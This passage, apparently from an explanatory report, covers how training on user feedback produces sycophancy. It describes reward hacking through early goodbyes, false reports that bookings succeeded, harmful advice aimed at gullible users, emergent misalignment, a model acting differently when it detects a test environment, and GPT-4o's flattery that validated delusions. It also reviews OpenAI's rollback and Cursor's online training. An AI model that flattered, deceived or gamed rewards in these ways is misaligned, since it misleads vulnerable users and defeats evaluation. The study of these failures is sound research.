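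Another problem is that users can rate advice before they see its results. If a chatbot encourages someone to quit a job, they can press thumbs up immediately and learn months later whether the advice was good. Users also cannot check everything an assistant does. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) gives the example of an assistant that tries to book a flight with software the user cannot see. If the booking fails and the assistant claims that it succeeded, the user may be pleased until the day of travel. Some users may also reward harmful replies on purpose, as the trolls who targeted Tay and BlenderBot might have done.

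Paid raters have some of the same weaknesses, but a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, whereas a user may have just described a problem and given an opinion on it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that feedback produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because a user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. If they are right, thumbs ratings from users encourage sycophancy more than the judgements of independent raters do.

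In its experiment with hearts, Meta trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three were trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and they differed only in the additional weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users in a live A/B test.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share for hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
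| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The last row is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, since people often left hearts when a conversation ended well. The aggressive version started ending conversations before users had finished, and it answered one person's repeated gibberish with a string of farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

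The gain in hearts was small in absolute terms. A 28 percent increase on a base of 0.1 percent is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, compared with roughly 2,000 extra goodbyes. Almost everyone who received the changed behaviour left no reaction, so the hearts can't show whether most users liked it. Han and colleagues still considered the moderate version a healthy balance, and they did not see the repetitive farewells in it.

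### What people's choices reward

Hearts are an unusually narrow signal. Developers have long used broader comparisons for post-training, in which people read two replies and pick the better one. In the best-known study of these comparisons, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from those features.

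It correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices on pairs it had not seen. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Each feature had a modest effect, at most about 6 percentage points with the others held equal, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

Sharma and colleagues then used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction 95 percent of the time. This was a harsh test, because the corrections gave no reasons and the researchers had picked each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts. When the corrections included an explanation, the reward model usually scored them higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45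 percent of the time.

The effect of Anthropic's training on those scores was less clear. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers instead generated up to 32 replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes and agreed with their wrong answers less often. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

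Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta criticized how researchers measure sycophancy. Because agreeing with a user who is right is helpful, they graded whether each claim deserved agreement, using the same Anthropic dataset and two others. In the Anthropic data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

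Much of the preference for agreement involved valid claims. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Who does the rating and what the developer asks them to judge seem to matter a great deal. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are the most similar to users who press thumbs up or down, because they rate replies to their own prompts. The result fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own questions, but the groups also differed in many other ways.

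Even when data rewards agreement for good reasons, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly without learning when it is appropriate. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for this problem. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. They then had an assistant write several replies to each question and kept the one that scored highest. Generating more replies increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement and reduced it on the rest, as their mathematics predicts.

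They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such replies more common. In the worked example, with w at 0.5, a penalty of 0.1 on the flattering reply would return it to its starting probability of 50 percent. With w at 0.25, their rule would impose no penalty, since flattery has already fallen below 50 percent. A developer whose current model flatters 5 percent of the time would probably want a stricter standard. The method also requires software that can reliably recognize unwarranted agreement, and training may teach the model to flatter in ways the software misses.

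Training can still make a model more sycophantic when an AI judge replaces human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading rules for 20 desirable qualities, including empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small Llama model under each rule and under a second rule that rewarded the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, models trained under the first set of rules agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent under the opposite rules. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. However, the researchers had searched for qualities likely to have this effect, and 20 qualities chosen at random shifted the rate in both directions.

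### Models trained on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested how far training on user approval could change a model's behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new version. Training data produced by the current version of a model is called on-policy data. Developers could collect it in the same way by repeatedly releasing a model and retraining it.

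The researchers chose settings where they expected harmful behaviour. In one, users with problems such as substance abuse rewarded the model for encouraging their habits. In another, the model's booking software failed, and users gave the model poor ratings if it admitted this. In others, users asked for advice about something risky or wanted support for their politics. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had gone through and endorsing extreme political views.

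It is not very surprising that a model learns to do harm if every user rewards harm, so the more important experiment had only 2 percent of users in the therapy setting reward it. The other 98 percent rewarded good advice. The background descriptions of the 2 percent suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while still advising the rest properly. It learned to tell the groups apart even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

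The formula for the optimum helps explain why the majority did not protect the minority. It applies separately to each conversation x, so replies to the 2 percent depend on which replies people like them reward. The other 98 percent affect those replies only where the model cannot tell the two groups apart.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples did not help much, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of making the trip. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, with no difference when only 2 percent of users were susceptible.

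The users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance what they would reward, so the study can't show how many real users would reward harmful advice or whether a company's other reward signals would counteract them. It does show that a small number of such users can be enough to cause damage, and that average scores may not reveal it.

### Does preference training create sycophancy?

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on training from people's preferences. Two studies from 2026 tested this explanation on open models whose developers had released checkpoints from each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three such model families, with 3 to 8 billion weights. The tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, whether it agreed with users' opinions, and whether it was too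 eager to validate people who asked for advice.

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After the previous stage, fine-tuning on example answers, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training could also have opposite effects on different tests. In Tülu 3, it raised agreement with opinions by 7.2 points but reduced abandonment of correct answers by 5.8 points.

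This is good evidence that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. However, other AI models wrote a sizable portion of the example answers, and those models had already been trained on preferences, so some of the sycophancy that appeared during fine-tuning may have come from them. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred replies in all three families' training data were, on average, more sycophantic by their internal measure than the rejected ones.

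Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers disagree partly because they lump different behaviours together. They tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions and measured two quantities on a logarithmic scale: how far the model's own answer led a wrong alternative, and how much a user's suggestion reduced that lead. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 2 will change the answer of a model that starts with a lead of 1, but not of one that starts with a lead of 3. Training that makes a model more confident may therefore make it change its answer less often, even if users influence it just as much.

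With those effects separated, every model with only pre-training already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to someone unreliable. These models mostly kept their answers when a user merely objected to a reply. Every checkpoint with later training changed its answers after such objections more often than the model it came from. So at least one kind of sycophancy arises in post-training, though this comparison alone does not show which stage causes it.

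These findings are compatible with the mathematics, in which training multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. Most of the sycophancy can come from earlier training, and reinforcement learning can still increase or reduce it. For a product update, where sycophancy comes from in general matters less than what changed between two successive versions, both of which have been through every stage of training. A small average effect across open models does not rule out a large one in a particular update with an unusual mix of rewards.

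Context can also affect a model's behaviour more than a moderate change in training does. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with no change in their weights.

### Effects beyond the target

Every reply depends on the same weights, so training on one kind of conversation can change the model's behaviour in others. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one of their settings consistently spread to variants with different subject matter, and often to their other settings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

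A model's agreement with users can increase even when nobody is training it on approval. Yang and colleagues found the largest late increase in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during its last stage of training. That stage used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method designed for tasks where software can check the answer. The researchers could not trace the cause in the training data because the developers had released the prompts and rewards from that stage but not the model's replies.

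Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly sabotage its user, as well as how to write insecure code.

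Unlike that experiment, ordinary updates use training data that is not uniformly harmful, usually reward several qualities at once, and limit the change with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Nothing in these studies suggests that adding a thumbs-up or thumbs-down signal will make an assistant malicious. Harmful behaviour also doesn't always spread, since the model that targeted 2 percent of users behaved harmfully only towards them. But a developer can't assume that an update meant to make replies friendlier will leave refusals, medical advice or corrections of users' mistakes unchanged.

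## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The second, published on 2 May, gave more detail about training and testing. Almost everything known about the cause comes from these posts or from people who have worked at OpenAI, since nobody outside the company has examined the withdrawn weights.

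### From release to rollback

OpenAI often merged many small training changes into one update, which made it hard to tell users what to expect. Its *Model Release Notes* list updates to GPT-4o at intervals of a few weeks to nearly three months. In August 2024 the company wrote that users tended to prefer the latest version, but that it was still researching how to describe differences between versions in detail. In January 2025 it mentioned that the model now used more emoji.

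In the entry for 25 April, OpenAI promised better decisions about when to save memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive in guiding conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. He also conceded that the model "glazes too much", meaning it flatters, and promised a fix, The Decoder reported. OpenAI later wrote that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, which seems a little inconsistent with Altman's post.

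OpenAI staff monitored usage and feedback for two days, then patched the system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began the rollback on Monday. They spread the rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. On Tuesday afternoon, Altman posted that it was complete for free users and should reach paying users later that day, according to Fortune.

Within a week, the name GPT-4o referred first to the old weights, then to the new weights, then to the new weights with a revised prompt, and then to the old weights again. A screenshot from those days does not show which combination of weights and prompt produced the reply.

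Users easily provoked the flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). More worryingly, Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported that ChatGPT reassured people who told it they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that it had supported delusions. The AI researcher Connor Leahy said that strangers were sending him at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" a day as usual, though he called this anecdotal.

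Reports like these cannot show how common the behaviour was. People share the strangest answers they get, and can set up a conversation to make a strange answer likely. OpenAI's description is stronger evidence, since the company could see the usage data and had no motive to exaggerate. OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions in ways the company had not intended.

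There is less evidence about how much the rollback helped. Afterwards, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It answered that she might be one in a metaphorical sense, but that there was no evidence that any human was an actual deity. Grok's answer to the same question was "Nah". ChatGPT's answer was still gentle but not delusional, and one question can't show much more than that without the withdrawn version's answer for comparison.

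### OpenAI's explanation

In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025) called this post relatively thin. In its second, more specific post, OpenAI said the combined changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

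The mechanism is plausible. In the invented example of the business plan, giving thumbs ratings a quarter of the total reward raised the probability of flattery from 5 to 27 percent. If another change, such as newer training data, tripled the odds of flattery, it would raise the probability from 5 to only 13 percent by itself, but to 52 percent when combined with the thumbs ratings. Someone who tested each change alone would have seen a moderate side effect and might have accepted it in return for other improvements. The larger combined effect requires only that each change multiply the odds of flattery.

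This explanation may not be correct. OpenAI offered it only as an early assessment, and did not identify the primary reward signal or say how much any signal contributed to the total. To test the explanation, its engineers could retrain the model with one change left out at a time and measure sycophancy in each version. Comparing all eight possible combinations of the three changes would show whether one change was enough or the combination mattered. Neither of OpenAI's posts reports such an ablation, and the later press investigation doesn't mention one.

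The rollback was a crude ablation because it removed all the changes at once. If the flattery subsided afterwards, something in the new version had probably caused the flattery, but we can't tell which part. The comparison is also imperfect because OpenAI had already changed the system prompt and did not say whether it kept the new wording after restoring the old weights.

The new weights changed how the model handled memory, which could have contributed to the sycophancy. The stored memories themselves could also have contributed. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. For some users, part of the apparent change in the model may therefore have come from their stored memories.

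OpenAI's two posts also leave it unclear how new the thumbs signal was. Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using the ratings to influence the model in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI had described thumbs feedback in its first post as an ordinary part of how it teaches models to apply its principles. Perhaps it had previously used the ratings less directly, for instance to select training examples, and turned them into a reward only with this update. If earlier versions had learned from the same ratings without such a dramatic effect, the fault lay more in how heavily OpenAI weighted them than in using them at all.

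### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI's offline evaluations, sets of prompts that developers run before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The new model generally did well, even on those that tested behaviour. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. This gap is surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, included an explicit instruction not to be sycophantic. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but wrote that their work had not yet become part of the release process.

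Safety tests could stop a release, but they were mostly designed to catch direct harm by malicious users. A model passes a typical test of this kind by refusing a forbidden request. Someone who sincerely believes in a bad plan and wants encouragement isn't asking for anything forbidden, so a model can pass the test and still encourage them. OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It measured some other misbehaviour, including deception, but used the results more to follow progress than to block launches. It reserved its more elaborate red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, for frontier models and risky new products, and a routine update to GPT-4o would probably not have counted as either.

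The staff who talked to the new model came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI has experienced staff try each candidate model in what it informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them felt that this one was slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Despite these concerns, the company released the update because its other tests had given good results and the users who had tried it seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision.

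### The New York Times account

Hill and Valentino-DeVries published a fuller account of the decision in November 2025, after the Times had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's permission and others anonymously. In their account, engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes, then narrowed them to a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety. OpenAI A/B tested these on users. People preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

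Return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, had introduced closer tracking of usage in 2023. He said this was controversial among colleagues who were used to judging research by how impressive it was. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company looks at return visits because they show that people find ChatGPT useful enough to come back to.

The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check on HH. A member told the Times that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

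This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. They could both be true if the team discussed it on Slack without recording a formal objection, and OpenAI did acknowledge that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. But the Times describes testers who had a name for the problem and somewhere to discuss it, which is a clearer warning than the vague unease in OpenAI's account. If the Times account is right, the decision to release is harder to defend.

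The Times was also more definite about the cause than OpenAI was. It reported that OpenAI's teams met on Monday to work out what had gone wrong, examined what had gone into HH, and discovered that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. That points to one main cause, whereas OpenAI's post, published four days after the meeting, tentatively blamed several changes. The article doesn't describe how the teams isolated the cause, so readers can't tell whether they ran a controlled comparison or picked the likeliest cause from the list of changes.

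### What the A/B test could show

OpenAI's small A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The company had trained HH partly on thumbs ratings, so good ratings in the tests mostly confirmed that the training had worked. They were weak evidence that the model had become better for users, because a model that had learned to flatter would also be expected to get good ratings.

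One way to see this is to ask how much a passed test should change a reviewer's mind. Bayes' rule gives

odds of sycophancy after a pass = odds before × P(pass | sycophantic) / P(pass | sound)

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an update is seriously sycophantic. If 80 percent of sound updates and 90 percent of sycophantic ones pass the A/B test, a pass raises that probability only to 11 percent. If testers also say that something feels off, and they say this about 60 percent of sycophantic updates and 15 percent of sound ones, the complaint multiplies the odds by four and raises the probability to 33 percent. These figures are invented, and the calculation requires the two results to be otherwise independent. But the example shows how a vague complaint from a few testers can be stronger evidence than a statistically solid result from thousands of users, if a sycophantic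 update would have produced the same result.

Experimental evidence supports the assumption that people favor flattery when they rate answers. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* summarizes a study in which participants consistently rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and more trustworthy. After talking to the sycophantic chatbots, they were also less willing to repair conflicts with other people and more convinced they were right. A company that collected only the ratings would have counted those conversations as successes.

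If the Times account is right, OpenAI made matters worse by using the A/B test to help choose HH from several finalists, rather than only to approve or reject it. Choosing the version that users like best is another round of optimizing for approval, even though it changes no weights. If the finalists differed in how much they flattered users, the test would tend to favour the one that flattered them most.

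The test could have revealed a model that was slow, broken or obviously irritating, and return visits at least measure something different from a click on one reply. But people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them, so this measure had the same weakness. Averages also hide rare harm. OpenAI later estimated, in figures the Times reported, that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 100,000 people would include about 70 such users, and their ratings would hardly affect the result even if the new version was dangerous for all of them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, similarly warned about using approval as a target wherever the median and mean outcomes diverge.

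Users in the test liked HH, but the public quickly turned against it. The Times describes the early complaints as coming from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. Flattery is also easier to notice when thousands of people compare screenshots and see that every idea gets the same praise, while one person told that an idea is brilliant may just be pleased. OpenAI has not published the size, length or detailed results of the A/B tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether most users ever came to dislike the new version.

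### Which version came back

OpenAI said only that it had returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o with more balanced behaviour. Secondary accounts disagree about which version it was. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identified it as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that it was a version from late March 2025, known internally as GG.

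The rollback is much more likely to have restored the March version than the November one. OpenAI's release notes record updates on 27 March and 25 April, then the reversal of "the most recent update" on 29 April. A return to November would also have undone the January and March updates. The Times adds that OpenAI stopped at GG to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The confusion may have come from the names available to programmers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found that the November version was still the most recent GPT-4o snapshot with a fixed date. The March version was available only through the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`. OpenAI had said it planned to bring the March improvements to a dated model, but it never released a snapshot of the later GPT-4o. Someone looking for the last stable version before April would naturally have found the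 November one.

GG, the version OpenAI restored, had problems too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic, and the Times counts GG among them. Some of the most troubling signs came before HH. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases stretched across the spring and summer, so most of them can't be attributed to HH, which was in service for four days.

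### Tests of GPT-4o by outsiders

Outsiders had little chance to test HH. In its March release note, OpenAI offered the new version to programmers through the API, but its April note mentioned no API version. The main independent tests of GPT-4o therefore concern other versions and don't measure how much worse HH was than GG.

Steven Adler (2025), who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked on 8 May in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* whether the restored version had solved the problem. He thought the company should certainly have had tests for sycophancy, but wondered what they would have shown.

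That doubt proved reasonable when others built such tests. Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, released in the summer of 2025, has one language model play an impressionable user in 30 simulated conversations with the model under test. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both scored above 86 points for safety, while a version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 22.4. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-5 but better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which surprised some observers quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI Craziness Notes*. Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4 did quite well in his own tests. He concluded that it was susceptible to the character in Spiral-Bench but not to the ones he had written. A sycophancy test can reverse the ranking of two models when the simulated user changes from an internet crank to a patient, so even a good test before the April release might have missed some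 of the behaviour that real users met.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison of the API with ChatGPT's actual interface. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with a language model playing someone who was drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or invented science. For half, research assistants copied every message by hand into the ChatGPT website, and for the other half, software sent the messages to the API. Two people then graded each reply for behaviour such as praise, escalation and treating a delusion as true.

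On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much of the harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after adjusting for how strong each instance was. GPT-5 showed only slightly more of the helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as common through the API as on the website, where the model referred people to outside help 40 times as often. OpenAI describes the API model as the one used in ChatGPT, so Kirgis and colleagues assumed that the weights were the same. Either much of GPT-4o's behaviour depended on what surrounded the model, or the weights differed and the API was a poor guide to what ChatGPT users had.

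The graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 on overall scores, but the main results held with each grader. The researchers ran the comparison after GPT-5's release, so the GPT-4o they tested was also a later version than HH. OpenAI had changed GPT-4o's system prompt at least once since April.

A wider comparison suggests that sycophancy was common in models both before and after HH. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested many companies' models and found that every one gave more arguments for a user's position than against it. Sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.136). Of the models tested, 64.8 percent were less sycophantic than the study's baseline, an average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. That average doesn't show how GPT-4o did on its own, and a version that lasted four days would not be visible in the trend.

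### A mistake or a predictable result?

OpenAI presented the episode mainly as a failure of review. By its account, it tried a promising new signal, lacked the test that would have caught the side effect, overruled staff who had noticed it, and fixed the problem within days. Willison also thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. On this view, the remedy is better testing, which OpenAI promised along with more power for testers to block a release.

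Others attributed the sycophancy to the training method. Mowshowitz argued that rewarding thumbs ratings or choosing models by A/B test will always push towards sycophancy, and complained that OpenAI had not committed to stop using such ratings as a reward. He quoted Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered it risky to include thumbs data at all. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, wrote that a model rewarded by user metrics will learn to manipulate users, whereas one rewarded for correct mathematics may find a technical loophole, which does little harm. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that experts saw no easy fix.

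The disagreement is largely about whether a developer can use approval safely by giving it a small enough share of the reward and checking the results. It was predictable that training on approval would increase sycophancy, since researchers had shown in 2023 that people's choices tend to reward agreement, and Anthropic had been evaluating models for sycophancy since 2022. The size of the increase was harder to predict. When Meta trained on heart reactions, its moderate setting did limited damage and its aggressive one did a great deal. This suggests that training on thumbs ratings need not produce a model as extreme as HH, but it is not evidence that the ratings are harmless at a lower setting.

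GG complicates both readings. If it was already too sycophantic, the quick rollback to it removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of sycophancy. If the thumbs signal was also new in April, GG had become sycophantic without it, so dropping the signal would not have been enough. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, also thought the episode was "far from just being a training methodology problem" and connected it to wider changes in the field.

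The programmer John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz also quoted, objected that outsiders didn't know enough to tell a simple deployment error from something much worse. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI had disclosed enough to condemn the decision to release, though not enough to explain how the sycophancy got into the model. That distinction seems fair. OpenAI admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy and had set aside its testers' doubts, and we can see that this was a mistake without an ablation. Only OpenAI could find out whether the update would have been acceptable if thumbs ratings had counted for less, by training that version and measuring it.

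### Replacement and retirement

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The new model was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, and some users complained that it was cold. Many wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored access to it. Wu, who collected 61,846 posts from the resulting Keep4o campaign on X, reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that some people needed more time to move their work to another model and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

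Even then, users who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. In September, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional subject, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI also still faced commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October Turley told staff the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and that he linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

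OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Four days later it removed `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the alias through which programmers had accessed the later versions. Researchers can still compare newer models with the dated snapshot of November 2024, but they can no longer run the version that caused the backlash or the one that replaced it, because OpenAI never offered a dated snapshot of either.

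## Models retrained several times a day on live users

OpenAI updated GPT-4o every few weeks or months. Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, has described updating two models several times a day based on users' behaviour: Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. This is online learning, and the evidence for it is much better than for Tay because Cursor has stated that it changes the weights and explained how. The performance figures for both models are Cursor's own.

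### Tab and the value of silence

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. If it is confident enough in its prediction, the editor shows a suggestion, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported more than 400 million requests a day.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess the next edit from the code so far, so the model should sometimes suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a separate filter for this in 2022, according to an outside analysis that Jain cites. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and the editor skipped any suggestion that scored below 15 percent. Cursor instead changed the Tab model itself so that it would produce fewer bad suggestions.

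Cursor trained Tab with the policy gradient, the rule that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Jain illustrates the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15. Since silence earns 0, the model does best by suggesting only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. More generally, if acceptance earns a and rejection loses c, the threshold is c / (a + c). Doubling the penalty to 0.5 would raise it to 40 percent. By choosing these numbers, the developer decides how many interruptions a useful suggestion is worth. Cursor's real reward also accounts for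 the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The policy gradient requires on-policy data, meaning data generated by the version of the model being updated. Suppose one version makes a certain poor suggestion 50% of the time, and an update cuts this to 10%. The suggestion is still five times as common in the old logs as in the new model's output, so another update from those logs would keep reducing it and might go too far. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users before it can collect suitable data for the next update. In September 2025, one round of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

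The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28 percent higher. If both figures are relative changes on similar traffic, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, but rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. Jain does not explain how Cursor compared the two models, or whether they differed in anything besides the online training.

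### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer reads and edits files, runs commands and searches code, often over many steps. Most of its training takes place in simulation. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in environments built to resemble real Cursor sessions.

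Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argued in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the computer that runs Composer's commands is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. But simulating the computer can also fail. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and then behaves differently.

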